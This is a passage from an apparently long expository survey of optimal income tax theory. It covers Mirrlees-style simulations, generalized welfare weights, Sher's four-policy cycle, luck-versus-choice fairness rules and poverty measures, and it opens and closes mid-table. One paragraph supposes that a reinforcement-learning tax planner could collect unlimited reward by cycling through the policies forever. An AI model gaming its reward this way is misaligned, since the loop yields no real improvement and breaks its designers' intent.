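|---|---|---|
| Near the 10th percentile | 24% | 32–36% |
| Just above the median | 21% | 28–31% |
| Near the 90th percentile | 19% | 25–27% |
| Above the 99th percentile | 16% | 20–21% |

The egalitarian objective raised rates most at the bottom. The grant went from about a sixth of average income to about a quarter.

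Mirrlees had expected a utilitarian analysis to support high tax rates and was surprised that it did not. Saez traces the low rates to two factual assumptions in Mirrlees's model, that people respond strongly to taxes, with elasticities between about 0.5 and 1, and that very high skills are rarer than real incomes suggest. Stern estimated from labor supply studies that people substitute between leisure and goods about half as readily as Mirrlees assumed. He found that the best marginal rate is 100% in the extreme case where they don't substitute at all. Mirrlees himself found that marginal rates rose to between 49% and 60% when he made skills far more unequal while keeping the egalitarian objective.

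Saez used the distribution of US earnings in 1992 and assumed that the government needs a quarter of output for purposes other than redistribution. He calculated tax schedules without income effects for a utilitarian planner with logarithmic utility and for maximin.

| | Utilitarian, *e* = 0.25 | Maximin, *e* = 0.25 | Utilitarian, *e* = 0.5 | Maximin, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average marginal rate, weighted by income | 51% | 68% | 38% | 52% |
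| Rate at the highest incomes | 68% | 68% | 51% | 51% |
| Grant, as a share of average income | 33% | 55% | 21% | 42% |

At the same elasticity, the utilitarian and maximin objectives give the same top rate. The gap between their schedules is widest at low incomes and shrinks steadily to zero as income rises. A utilitarian planner who assumes an elasticity of 0.25 and a maximin planner who assumes 0.5 choose almost the same average rate (51% and 52%), so the average rate alone is not enough to tell which planner designed the tax. The full schedule is enough, because the maximin planner combines a larger grant with a much lower top rate.

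All of Saez's schedules are U-shaped. Marginal rates start high, fall until income reaches about 75,000 dollars, rise until about 200,000 and then level off. The maximin schedule also rises in that middle range, unlike the ones Boadway and Jacquet describe, because *a* falls between about 80,000 and 200,000 dollars in the US data.

*Optimal Income Taxation: Mirrlees Meets Ramsey* (Heathcote and Tsujiyama, 2021) covers a wider range of objectives. In its model of the US economy, families can insure privately against part of their income risk. The planner multiplies each household's utility by a Pareto weight equal to its productivity raised to the power −*θ*. At *θ* = −1, a household that is twice as productive gets twice the weight. With the model's logarithmic utility, this values an extra dollar nearly equally for every household. The second row uses the *θ* that best fits actual US taxes.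 The grant is the net transfer to the lowest-earning household, in 2007 dollars.

| Objective | Average marginal rate | Grant | Output, relative to the US system | Marginal rates as income rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = −1 | 8.2% | −6,925 | +10.6% | Mostly fall |
| *θ* = −0.517 | 33.4% | 5,235 | 0% | Rise |
| Utilitarian (*θ* = 0) | 49.1% | 15,400 | −7.3% | Rise |
| Maximin | 71.1% | 32,574 | −22.0% | Fall |

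The schedule is U-shaped at *θ* = 1, which falls between the last two rows. Greater aversion to inequality therefore raises rates overall but does not make them steadily more progressive.

The utilitarian schedule starts at a rate of 5.5% for the least productive households. The rate stays mostly between 30% and 40% for wages up to about 15 dollars an hour and peaks at 66.9% near 350 dollars an hour. At the very top, no planner in this model can gain from a rate above 71.4%, so the utilitarian planner has little room to raise rates further.

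Heathcote and Tsujiyama also calculate how much revenue this planner is willing to lose because people earn less when tax rates rise. At a wage of 71 dollars an hour, it raises the rate until 71 cents of the next dollar of tax would be lost this way. At about 8 dollars an hour, it stops when only 3 cents would be lost. The large grant has already made consumption at the bottom fairly equal, so the planner sees little benefit in taxing the moderately poor to help the very poorest. A maximin planner puts more weight on helping the very poorest and raises those rates sharply.

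A greater need for revenue can also change the tax schedule in much the same way as more egalitarian weights. When Heathcote and Tsujiyama raised the government's other spending from about 19% of output to 40% and then 70%, the utilitarian schedule became flatter and eventually U-shaped. They explain Saez's U-shape in the same way, since the government in his simulations had to collect far more revenue than theirs. High tax rates on low earners may therefore reflect either concern for the poorest or high government spending.

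Households' risk aversion has a similar effect. Raising it from 1 to 5 while keeping the planner utilitarian increased the grant to 35,669 dollars, more than under maximin with logarithmic utility. Part of the reason is that more risk-averse people work harder to make up for what they lose in tax, so high rates reduce work less.

### Aversion that depends on how well off society is

All these simulations fix the planner's inequality aversion in advance. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) lets it depend on society's overall level of welfare. The paper's example is medical triage, where hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients but in a disaster try to save as many lives as possible.

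A simple switch between the two rules can leave the planner with no rule that is consistent with its own outcome. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of survival, another has a 60% chance, and a single ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.5. The planner maximizes average survival in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and otherwise maximizes the lowest chance of survival. Under the crisis rule, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 0.55, so there is no crisis. Under the normal rule, the weaker patient gets it and the lowest chance is 0.3, so there is a crisis.

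Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the welfare level used to choose the weights equal the welfare level that those weights produce. In their simplest version, society's welfare *v* solves

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average utility + *v* × lowest utility

As *v* rises from 0 to 1, the objective moves from utilitarian to maximin. Doubling everyone's utility can change how this objective ranks two outcomes, which never happens under the standard formula with a fixed *ε*. For example, two people with utilities of 0.1 and 0.5 have higher welfare than two people with 0.22 each, 0.25 against 0.22. If all four utilities double, the equal pair has the higher welfare, 0.44 against 0.43.

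Echenique and colleagues apply the idea to ventilators, not taxes. Saez's simulations suggest roughly how it would affect taxes, because his utilitarian and maximin columns mark the two ends of the range. As a society grew richer, its average tax rate and grant would move toward the maximin figures, while the top rate would stay the same. In a deep recession, the grant would shrink relative to average income, which many people would find perverse. Echenique and colleagues also work out the reverse rule, which gives the worst-off more priority in bad times, and cite governments that shifted education spending toward vulnerable students during crises.

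Both rules need a fixed unit of utility as well as the fixed zero point that the standard formula needs. Survival chances have both, but the utility of income has no natural unit. Doubling the unit of utility could therefore reverse a tax designer's choice between two schedules, as doubling the utilities did in the example.

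## Can ideas of fairness beyond utility be written as weights?

The objectives compared so far weight people by how well off they are. Many people also care about how much tax someone already pays, or why someone has no income. *Fairness and Paretian Social Welfare Functions* (Berg and Piacquadio, 2022) cites a survey in which Saez and Stantcheva asked who most deserved a $1,000 tax break. One family earned $50,000 and paid $15,000 in tax, while another earned $40,000 and paid $5,000. Both had $35,000 left, so a planner that looks only at consumption would weight their dollars equally. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the family that paid more tax.

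Saez and Stantcheva proposed to handle such cases by letting the designer write the welfare weights down directly. They call these generalized welfare weights.

### Starting from the weights

In the standard approach, the designer picks a social welfare function, and the weights follow from it. Saez and Stantcheva instead start with the weights and use no social welfare function. A person's weight depends on their consumption, income and any other characteristic that bears on fairness. It can depend on traits that do not affect utility, such as family background, and ignore things that do, such as a taste for leisure.

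To judge a small reform that leaves government revenue unchanged, the designer multiplies the change in each person's tax bill by that person's weight and adds up the results. The reform is desirable if the total is negative. Suppose a reform raises taxes by 10 dollars on someone with a weight of 0.6. Some revenue disappears because people work less, so the reform cuts taxes by only 8 dollars for someone with a weight of 1. The total is 6 minus 8, or −2, so the reform is desirable. As in the example with 1,000 taxpayers, changes in how much people work matter only through their effect on revenue.

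A tax system is locally optimal if no small reform of this kind passes the test. The formula for marginal tax rates in the previous section follows from the same condition, so it also works with weights based on fairness, provided the designer first averages the weights of everyone who earns the same income. If no weight is negative, the result also satisfies the Pareto principle for small reforms.

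### From fairness judgments to tax rates

Libertarians believe that people are entitled to what they earn. Saez and Stantcheva express this view by making a person's weight rise with the tax that person pays. If incomes were fixed, Edgeworth's utilitarian planner would equalize them completely, but a planner with purely libertarian weights would not redistribute at all, because any transfer would raise the payer's weight above the recipient's.

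Mixed weights give results in between. In one version, a person's weight depends on their consumption minus *α* times their tax, and falls as that difference grows. With fixed incomes, the best tax then has a constant marginal rate of 1/(1 + *α*), which is 50% at *α* = 1. If two people earn $20,000 and $80,000, the richer one would give the poorer one $15,000, leaving them with $35,000 and $65,000. These weights are also higher for the family that the survey respondents said deserves the tax break.

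Attitudes to benefits raise a different problem. A utilitarian planner gives the same weight to two people who live on the same transfer, even if one is unable to work and the other would take a job if there were no transfers. Saez and Stantcheva call people of the latter kind "free loaders" and show what happens when their weight is zero. In their model, people either work for a fixed wage or live on a transfer that workers pay for. The best tax rate on work is

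*τ* = (1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g* + *e*)

where *g* is the average weight of workers relative to the whole population, and *e* is the elasticity of total earnings.

Suppose 80% of people work, 10% would not work even without a transfer, and 10% are freeloaders. Let a non-worker's dollar be worth three times a worker's, and let *e* be 0.25. A planner that weights all non-workers equally has a *g* of 0.71 and sets a tax rate of 53%. If freeloaders get no weight and the other numbers stay fixed, *g* rises to 0.91 and the rate falls to 27%. If non-workers' average weight falls far enough, the best policy subsidizes low-paid work instead of taxing it. In a recession, a smaller share of people without jobs could find one, so their average weight rises and the best transfer becomes more generous. Echenique and colleagues' simplest rule would instead make the transfer less generous in a recession.

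The last example is a tax that depends on height. Tall people earn more on average, so a utilitarian planner would use height as a "tag", an observable trait that helps predict earning ability, and would tax tall and short people with the same income differently. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl worked out such a tax in 2010 as a critique of utilitarian tax theory. The tax violates horizontal equity, the principle that people with the same ability to pay should pay the same tax.

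Saez and Stantcheva capture this objection by putting all the weight on whichever group the tax system treats worse. When the system treats both groups alike, everyone has the same weight, but a reform that would treat them differently is judged only by its effect on the group it would treat worse. A tag is then acceptable only if it benefits the group that pays the higher rate.

That can happen, but only in unusual circumstances. Suppose two groups would each earn the same total without taxes, and their elasticities are 0.25 and 1. Revenue from the more responsive group peaks at a tax rate of 50%. If a common rate of 40% raises enough money, the government should keep it. If it would need a common rate of 60%, it can instead cut the responsive group's rate to 50%. This raises more revenue from that group and pays for cutting the other group's rate to about 58%, so both groups gain.

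These weights give complete priority to avoiding unequal treatment. As long as the tax system treats the groups differently, the planner ignores whether the people it helps are rich or poor. The weights also depend on the reform being considered, not just on people's current circumstances.

The method is attractive to someone writing software because it turns a fairness rule into a function that takes a few inputs and returns a number. A program can compute the weight of every simulated person, try a small change to the tax schedule, keep the change if it passes the test, and repeat. It can also identify the free loaders by rerunning the simulation without transfers, which no government can do with a real economy. Saez and Stantcheva also write equality of opportunity and poverty relief as weights. *Normative dimensions of optimal income taxation using observable variables*, a student thesis,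 runs seven principles of distributive justice through the formula and finds that the best tax rates are sensitive to the choice of principle.

### Four tax policies that form a cycle

A function that evaluates each small reform sensibly may still produce contradictory results when the reforms are combined. Sher (2024) proves in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that these contradictions arise whenever the weights lack a particular structure.

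Sher uses two principles to extend judgments about small reforms to large ones. If every small step along a smooth path of tax policies is an improvement, the policy at the end is better than the one at the start. If every step is neutral, the two policies are equally good. Both principles hold automatically for a planner that maximizes a social welfare function.

In the model that Sher borrows from Saez and Stantcheva, a person's utility depends on their consumption minus the cost of their effort, measured in dollars. Weights are "structurally utilitarian" if a person's weight can change only when that person's utility changes. Two people with equal utility may still have different weights, for example because one has a disability.

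Sher shows that structurally utilitarian weights are exactly the ones that come from a generalized utilitarian objective. Such an objective applies an increasing function to each person's utility and adds up the results. The function may differ from person to person. All other weights lead to a cycle among four tax policies that raise equal revenue.

Libertarian weights fail the condition because a person can pay more tax and be no worse off if their marginal tax rate also falls. Sher uses this to build a cycle. The version below adds dollar amounts and some untaxed income.

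Suppose everyone has the same abilities and tastes. At a marginal tax rate of zero, a person earns 40,000 dollars with effort that is as bad for them as losing 20,000 dollars. At a marginal rate of 100%, they earn nothing. Everyone also has 10,000 dollars of untaxed income. Half the population is labeled A and half B. The labels make no difference to anyone's life, but the government can set a different marginal rate and fixed charge for each group.

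| Policy | A's marginal rate | A's total tax | B's marginal rate | B's total tax | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100% | 100 | 0% | 19,900 | 9,900 | 10,100 |
| 3 | 0% | 20,100 | 100% | −100 | 9,900 | 10,100 |
| 4 | 0% | 20,000 | 100% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Moving from policy 1 to policy 2 shifts 100 dollars of tax from each B to each A. Each B pays much more tax, so B's dollars have the higher weight and the change is an improvement.

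Between policies 2 and 3, the government gradually swaps the two marginal rates, adjusting the fixed charges along the way so that nobody's utility changes. Sher chooses the path of the rates so that revenue stays constant too. The two policies are therefore equally good.

Now A pays much more tax and has the higher weight, so moving to policy 4, which shifts 100 dollars of tax from A back to B, is again an improvement. Finally, the government swaps the marginal rates back. This restores policy 1 without anyone gaining or losing, so policy 1 ranks as better than itself.

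The labels simplify the example, but Sher proves that a cycle also exists without them, when everyone faces the same tax schedule. In that case the government usually cannot change the schedule and leave everyone as well off as before, so the neutral steps are ones in which the weighted gains and losses cancel out.

The proof covers weights that are positive and change smoothly. It does not cover the free-loader weights, because a person's weight drops to zero when they stop working. These weights still violate Sher's condition, since someone who is indifferent between working and living on the transfer has the same utility either way but different weights.

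More ordinary weights can also lead to cycles. In Sher's model, this happens with any weight that depends on consumption but ignores the cost of work, including *c*^(−*γ*) for any *γ* above zero. If utility is instead the logarithm of consumption minus a separate cost of effort, a weight of 1/*c* is marginal utility and comes from the utilitarian sum. A designer therefore needs to know how people trade off work against consumption to tell whether a weight function is consistent.

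### What an optimizer would do with inconsistent weights

The AI Economist's planner maximizes a single score, so it ranks policies consistently, even if the score has other faults. A program that uses weights to approve one small reform after another risks cycling back to a policy it already replaced.

Suppose a dollar has a weight of 1.5 for someone who pays 20,000 dollars in tax and a weight of 1 for someone who pays nothing. Each of the two improvements in the cycle then produces a weighted gain of about 50 dollars for every pair of one A and one B. A full cycle produces a gain of about 100 dollars per pair, even though it ends where it began. A reinforcement-learning planner rewarded with the weighted gain from each reform could therefore collect unlimited reward by repeating the cycle forever.

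A program that always took the best available step would probably escape this loop. All four policies are wasteful because they impose a marginal rate of 100% on half the population, and cutting that rate could make people better off without reducing revenue. The program would move toward a policy with a fixed charge of 10,000 dollars per person and no marginal tax. Sher's theorem proves that cycles exist among the possible policies, but it doesn't prove that every search will run into one.

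Even a search that stops may stop at a different place depending on where it started and which reforms it tried first. This can also happen with an ordinary objective, but then the designer can run the search several times and keep the result with the highest score. Generalized weights provide no score for comparing the results. Saez and Stantcheva call it a disadvantage that their theory cannot rank several local optima, though they expect most applications to have only one.

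Adding up the weighted gains along the way does not solve the problem, because the total depends on the route. Going from policy 1 to policy 4 by swapping the marginal rates gives a total gain of zero, while going through policies 2 and 3 gives 100.

### Is it enough for the method to be local?

Saez and Stantcheva presented their theory as local from the start. Under this defense, a designer needs the weights only at the tax system under review, so contradictions between distant policies do not matter.

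Sher gave two replies in a 2021 draft of the article. First, if the current system is not optimal, the designer must search other systems for one that is, and so needs weights there too. Second, the method is meant to explain what makes one person more deserving than another. Once a designer has stated how weights depend on people's circumstances, that rule applies to many tax systems, and it is fair to ask whether the resulting comparisons agree with each other.

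Sher also considers a survey respondent who ranks tax policies consistently but cares about more than utility. If a researcher describes this person's views with libertarian weights, the description must get at least one pair of policies wrong, because the weights produce a cycle and the person's ranking does not. Sher grants that real people may not rank policies consistently, but objects to a method that can represent their values only if they are inconsistent.

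Another possible defense is that some set of Pareto weights always fits a local optimum, as it does any efficient outcome, but the designer can work out those weights only after finding the optimum. In the free-loader model, the weights are zero for people who stay out of work because of the transfer at the final tax rate, and nobody can identify those people until that rate is known.

The local defense is reasonable for an official deciding on one small change to an existing tax, but it is much weaker for an AI planner, which may try thousands of tax schedules far from the current one and has to choose among them.

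### Putting fairness into a consistent objective

Sher suggests that some moral views may require giving up the Pareto principle. A libertarian who regards taxation as a kind of theft objects mainly because taking the money violates people's rights, not because heavily taxed people should get extra dollars. A planner could represent this view by assigning a degree of wrong to each tax payment and minimizing the total wrong while raising the revenue it needs.

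This planner would have a consistent ranking but could make everyone worse off. Suppose the wrong grows faster than the payment, so that taking 20,000 dollars from one person is worse than taking 10,000 from each of two. In the example with A and B, the government could charge everyone a marginal rate of about 71% and a total tax of 10,000 dollars. Everyone would be just as well off as under policy 1, and revenue would be the same. The planner would prefer this policy to policy 1, even if it lowered every person's utility by a dollar.

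Other economists keep the Pareto principle and build fairness into the social welfare function. In *Fairness Gaps for Earnings Tax Design*, Ooghe, Schokkaert and Serruys (2025) start from the utility, measured in dollars, that each person would have in a fair society. A person's "fairness gap" is their actual utility minus this benchmark. Social welfare is the average of the gaps after a transformation that gives more importance to people further below their benchmark.

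This objective does not produce a cycle when applied to the four policies above. A and B are identical, so they have the same benchmark. Policies 1 and 4 are equally good because they leave A and B with equal gaps. Policies 2 and 3 are equally bad because they create the same inequality between the two people. Some libertarians would object to this consistent ranking because it depends on how much utility people lose, not how much money the government takes. Under policy 1, A pays nothing but has no reason to work, while B pays 20,000 dollars, and the objective treats their complaints as equal.

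Berg and Piacquadio also measure how much people lose relative to a fair allocation, and give priority to those who lose more. They add a rule that someone who deserves a higher income should not end up with less than someone who deserves a lower one. They call this rule horizontal equity, but it does not concern tags. In their simulations of the US economy, a utilitarian planner sets marginal rates above 60%, reaching 80% at some incomes. If people largely deserve their income opportunities and the planner has little concern for progressivity, the rates are about 20 percentage points lower, roughly in line with the actual US system.

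Both methods require the designer to say what a fair allocation would be. Ooghe and colleagues express this choice as a parameter that ranges from no compensation for differences in earning ability (the libertarian end) to full compensation. A second parameter sets how much priority to give people with the worst gaps.

They tested the method on data for single people without children in Belgium, comparing four reforms that would each give a little extra income to a different group: the unemployed, or the lowest-, middle- or highest-earning third of workers. The evaluation depended heavily on the degree of compensation for earning ability, probably more than on the degree of priority for the worst gaps. The results also changed drastically when the model allowed for people who want a job but cannot find one, instead of assuming that everyone without work had chosen not to work.

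## Should taxes compensate for bad luck but not for choices?

Ooghe and colleagues' results depended on whether people without work had chosen not to work. Many people think that choice affects what society owes those without work. On this view, society should make up for disadvantages people did not choose, such as low talent, poor parents or bad health, but not for the results of effort or a taste for free time. Philosophers including Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen developed the idea in the 1980s. Economists call the unchosen causes "circumstances" and say people are responsible for the rest.

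In *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018) divide the idea that taxes should compensate for bad luck but not for choices into two aims. Compensation means that people with the same tastes should end up equally well off, whatever their skills. Neutrality means that people with the same skills should pay the same tax or receive the same transfer, however much they choose to work. Maximizing a utilitarian sum generally achieves neither aim, and it is usually impossible to achieve both in full.

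### Why the two aims conflict

Suppose two people can earn $30 an hour and two can earn $15. In each pair, one person is hardworking and wants to work 2,000 hours a year, while the other is easygoing and wants to work 1,000, whatever the wage. The government knows everyone's skill and tastes, and taxes people only to redistribute income.

Compensation requires the two hardworking people to have the same amount to spend, because they work the same hours. They earn 60,000 and 30,000 dollars, so the less skilled one must receive 30,000 dollars more than the other in net transfers. The two easygoing people earn 30,000 and 15,000 dollars, so their difference must be 15,000 dollars. Neutrality requires the same tax for both high-skilled people and the same transfer for both low-skilled people, which makes the difference the same for both pairs.

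The table shows what each person has to spend under three policies. The first taxes each high-skilled person $11,250 and gives the same amount to each low-skilled person. The other two follow a method from Fleurbaey and Maniquet, explained below.

| Person | Earnings | Neutral transfers | Reference wage of $15 | Reference wage of $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardworking, high-skilled | 60,000 | 48,750 | 41,250 | 48,750 |
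| Hardworking, low-skilled | 30,000 | 41,250 | 41,250 | 48,750 |
| Easygoing, high-skilled | 30,000 | 18,750 | 26,250 | 18,750 |
| Easygoing, low-skilled | 15,000 | 26,250 | 26,250 | 18,750 |

Neutral transfers leave the hardworking high-skilled person $7,500 ahead of the hardworking low-skilled person, and the easygoing high-skilled person $7,500 behind the easygoing low-skilled person. A higher wage is worth more to someone who works longer, so no single transfer can offset the wage difference at both levels of effort. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as when everyone has the same tastes or the same wage.

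A further difficulty is that a real income tax must treat two of the four people alike, because both earn 30,000 dollars. Saez and Stantcheva describe a government that wants to favor hardworking people with low skills but cannot tell them apart from "lazy" people with high skills.

### Measuring a person's situation without comparing utilities

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's main solution keeps compensation and weakens neutrality. It combines the Pareto principle with two other axioms. One supports transfers that narrow a gap between two people with the same tastes, and the other rules out redistribution when everyone has the same skill. Fleurbaey and Maniquet had earlier derived a tax rule from similar principles in *Fair Income Tax* (2006).

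To apply the axioms, the designer picks a reference wage. A person's score is the fixed sum that would leave them as satisfied as they are now if they could also work as much as they liked at the reference wage. If the reference wage is $15, the hardworking person would earn $30,000 by working 2,000 hours. They have $41,250 to spend, so their score is the difference, $11,250. The designer then maximizes the lowest score.

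The score depends only on how each person ranks combinations of work and consumption. Nobody has to compare how much satisfaction different people get, and a person who is hard to please gets no extra money for it.

Both reference wages in the table achieve full compensation, since people with the same tastes have equal amounts to spend. Neutrality holds only among people who earn the reference wage. At $15, both low-skilled people receive $11,250, but the hardworking high-skilled person pays $18,750 and the easygoing one $3,750. At $30, both high-skilled people pay the same, but the hardworking low-skilled person receives five times as much as the easygoing one. A lower reference wage therefore favors people who dislike work over people who work long hours. Fleurbaey and Maniquet see a case for using the lowest wage in the population, partly because unskilled people may avoid work when the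 jobs open to them are bad.

The designer could also calculate each person's score using that person's own wage. The score then equals the transfer the person receives, and a planner that maximizes the lowest score taxes nobody, which is the libertarian result. So an instruction to help the worst-off can lead to heavy redistribution or none, depending on how the designer measures who is worst off.

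### Lower taxes on the hardworking poor

Suppose a household on the lowest wage earns 25,000 dollars if it works full time. With the lowest wage as the reference, the planner wants to raise the smallest transfer that anyone earning between zero and 25,000 dollars receives. If the transfer falls from 12,000 dollars at zero earnings to 8,000 at 25,000, the smallest transfer is 8,000. Cutting every transfer in this range to 8,000 leaves the smallest unchanged and saves money, which the planner can use to raise them all. The best schedule therefore pays the same transfer throughout the range, so the marginal tax rate is zero up to 25,000 dollars. Above that, the planner sets rates to raise as much revenue as possible.

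Fleurbaey and Maniquet's planner lets the hardworking poor keep every dollar they earn, unlike the ordinary maximin planner. Saez and Stantcheva translate this schedule into welfare weights that average one for people who earn less than the full-time minimum and are zero for people who earn more. The remaining weight falls on those who earn exactly that minimum.

Other versions favor these workers more strongly. In the 2006 article, the best tax schedule is the one that minimizes the highest average tax rate on low incomes. This schedule gives the greatest subsidies to people with the lowest skill who work the longest hours. *Help the Low Skilled or Let the Hardworking Thrive?* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2007) shows that some fairness principles lead to progressive taxes and others to a tax exemption below the minimum wage.

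The reference wage also affects judgments of existing policies. Under the 2013 US income tax for a couple with two children, households with no earnings and those working full time at the minimum wage rank as equally badly off if the reference wage is 76% of the minimum wage. A lower reference wage gives all the priority to households with no earnings, and a higher one gives it to the working poor. The US welfare reform of 1996 counts as an improvement only if the reference wage is high enough.

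### Roemer's rule: compare people at the same rank

The economist John Roemer proposed a different way to separate luck from effort. He sorts people into groups that share circumstances, such as their parents' education, and measures a person's effort by how their earnings rank within their group. Someone at the 80th percentile among children of poorly educated parents counts as having tried as hard as someone at the 80th percentile among children of graduates, even if the second person earns far more.

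At each rank, the planner looks only at the worst-off group. The social score is the average of these lowest outcomes over all ranks. In the four-person example, with skill as the circumstance and spending as the outcome, neutral transfers score 30,000, the average of 41,250 and 18,750. Both reference-wage policies score 33,750. They score higher under Roemer's rule because they compensate fully for differences in skill. They tie because the rule gives no weight to how much more the hardworking get than the easygoing.

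Roemer's planner is indifferent to rewards for effort, which is different from being neutral about them. If everyone has the same circumstances, the planner maximizes the average outcome, which means maximizing total income when the outcome is income. But if the outcome is a utility that rises more slowly as people get richer, the planner may still tax hard workers to help people who had the same opportunities but worked less.

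Saez and Stantcheva turn the rule into weights by giving a weight of one to people who consume no more than the average at their rank and zero to everyone else. If there are two backgrounds, all the weight goes to people from the disadvantaged one. The average weight above any income is then the share of people above it who come from the disadvantaged background, divided by that background's share of the whole population.

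They apply this to Americans born in 1980 and 1981, counting as disadvantaged anyone whose parents had below-median income. The table compares the resulting tax rates with those of a utilitarian planner with logarithmic utility, assuming an elasticity of 0.5.

| Income percentile | Share above it from disadvantaged background | Average weight above it | Marginal rate, Roemer | Marginal rate, utilitarian |
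|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 44.3% | 0.89 | 53% | 67% |
| 50th | 37.3% | 0.75 | 45% | 58% |
| 90th | 23.6% | 0.47 | 34% | 42% |
| 99th | 17.0% | 0.34 | 46% | 54% |
| 99.9th | 16.5% | 0.33 | 47% | 56% |

Roemer's rule gives lower tax rates because many high earners had parents with below-median incomes, so the average weight at the top stays near one third instead of approaching zero. In a society with less mobility, fewer top earners would come from poor families and the top rate would be higher. An uncomfortable implication of the rule is that a millionaire with poor parents has a weight of one, while a destitute person with rich parents has a weight of zero.

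### A parameter for aversion to unequal opportunity

Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, propose a less extreme objective. They first calculate the average utility *U* of each group *s* that shares the same circumstances, usually with logarithmic utility. They then combine the groups using each one's population share *q*:

*V* = −(1/*θ*) × ln Σ *q*ₛ e^(−*θU*ₛ)

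The parameter *θ* measures aversion to unequal opportunity. *V* approaches the utilitarian average as *θ* approaches zero, and depends only on the worst-off group as *θ* grows without limit. Between these extremes, each group's utility has a weight proportional to *q*ₛ e^(−*θU*ₛ), so worse-off groups count for more than their population share.

In one example, 20% of people have rich parents and 80% have poor parents. Everyone earns either 1 or 2 dollars, and the chance of earning 2 is 90% with rich parents and 40% with poor parents. With logarithmic utility and *θ* = 2, the weight on the group with poor parents rises from 80% to 89%. An extra dollar then counts twice as much for someone with poor parents as for someone with the same income and rich parents. Within each group, a dollar still counts more at lower incomes, so a poor person with rich parents keeps some weight.

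Wienand and colleagues use the measure to rank societies, not taxes. In US survey data, a 10% difference in parents' income was associated with a difference in children's income of about 2% for people born in the 1940s and 4.4% for those born in the 1980s. The 1940s cohort ranks highest and the 1980s cohort lowest at every *θ*, but the order of the three cohorts between them depends on *θ*. Among the 50 largest commuting zones (local labor markets), Bridgeport ranks 7th and Los Angeles 39th when *θ* is zero. When only the worst-off group counts, Los Angeles ranks higher. No zone keeps the same rank across all values of *θ*.

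As a tax objective, *V* would be consistent, but in this form it ignores the effort of earning income, as equality-times-productivity does.

### Where does luck end and choice begin?

The methods differ on whether talent counts as luck. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's model treats a person's whole wage as luck, including any part that came from years of study. Saez and Stantcheva's application of Roemer's rule treats everything except parents' income as merit, including inborn ability.

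In Roemer's rule, the list of circumstances can matter as much as any inequality-aversion parameter. If the designer lists none, everyone belongs to one group and the planner maximizes the average outcome. If the list is so detailed that each person forms a separate group, the rule attributes no differences to effort and becomes maximin, which maximizes the outcome of the worst-off person. A designer can therefore change the objective from the average to maximin by adding variables to a dataset.

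Dislike of work is also hard to classify as luck or choice. It may reflect a taste for leisure, poor health or upbringing. Saez and Stantcheva's free-loader weights treat a strong enough dislike of work as a reason for help, while Fleurbaey and Maniquet's neutrality treats it as a taste. If upbringing distorted a person's tastes, Fleurbaey and Maniquet would have to judge their situation by the tastes the person would otherwise have had. This would require giving up the Pareto principle, because the planner would no longer respect what people actually want.

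Even when luck and earnings can be clearly separated, taxes can change how much of people's income comes from luck. In one of Saez and Stantcheva's examples, the objective gives positive weight only to people who pay at least as much in tax as they gained from above-average luck. If taxes are low, people work hard and most income is earned, so low taxes seem fair. If taxes are high, people work less and luck makes up more of the remaining income, so high taxes seem fair too. Even a 100% tax can seem fair, because nobody earns anything and all remaining income comes from luck. A program searching for a fair tax could stop at either extreme. Fleurbaey and Maniquet avoid this by measuring a person's loss from taxes and bad luck together, at that person's own wage. A tax that discourages work then counts as a loss, even though it leaves fewer earnings to protect.

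The data requirements differ too. Roemer's weights require records that link people's incomes to their backgrounds, and every added circumstance divides the sample into smaller groups. To compare two given tax schedules, Fleurbaey and Maniquet's method requires little more than the minimum wage and the reference wage, provided that minimum-wage workers are spread across all the incomes they could earn. Finding the best schedule requires much more, including how wages and tastes vary together. Earnings records alone cannot show this because they do not separate long hours from high pay.

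### Is it harsh on people who choose badly?

If the government never redistributes between people with the same wage, those who work little may become very poor. *Preference Responsibility versus Poverty Reduction in the Taxation of Labor Incomes* (Henry de Frahan and Maniquet, 2021) responds to this objection by adding poverty reduction as a separate aim.

Henry de Frahan and Maniquet cannot define poverty simply as income below a line without violating the Pareto principle. Someone may prefer a short working week and $14,000 to a long one and $20,000, so pushing that person over the line would make them worse off. Their definition instead counts someone as poor only if every combination of work and consumption that the person finds as good as their own lies below the poverty line. A transfer from someone clearly above the line to someone who is poor in this sense and works the same hours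 never lowers social welfare.

In a calibration to the US economy, the best marginal tax rates are zero or negative on low incomes and become positive abruptly at about $16,000. This schedule roughly matches the shape of actual US taxes for households with children, which include a wage subsidy for low earners.

This answers only part of the objection. Where marginal tax rates are negative, support rises with earnings, so a person who does not work receives less than a neighbor with a low-paid job. And someone with very little money does not count as poor if they would be equally content working more and living above the poverty line.

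A designer who finds this too harsh can return to Fleurbaey and Maniquet's measure and lower the reference wage. At a reference wage of zero, the planner maximizes the minimum income, whatever people's reasons for not working. Lowering the reference wage makes the measure less neutral toward people who work hard, but it also protects people whose apparent distaste for work is really an illness that the tax authority cannot see.

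## Can the target be poverty, sufficiency or capability instead of welfare?

A planner that maximizes the minimum income ignores how hard people work for their money. Similarly, Besley and Coate (1992) observe in *Workfare versus Welfare* that most governments do not try to measure the value of free time when they decide who is poor. Some philosophers want the planner to ensure that everyone has enough, and others want it to expand what people are able to do and be. None of these objectives adds up utilities, so each can favor a policy that the people affected do not want.

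### Counting the poor and measuring their shortfall

The headcount is the share of people with incomes below a poverty line. The poverty gap is everyone's average shortfall as a fraction of the line, counting people above the line as zero. The squared poverty gap is the same average, but with each person's fraction squared first.

Suppose ten people live in a country with a poverty line of $12,000. Three of them are poor, with incomes of $11,000, $8,000 and $2,000. Their shortfalls add up to $15,000, so the poverty gap is 15,000 ÷ (10 × 12,000), or 12.5%. The government has $5,000 to give away.

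| | Headcount | Poverty gap | Squared poverty gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
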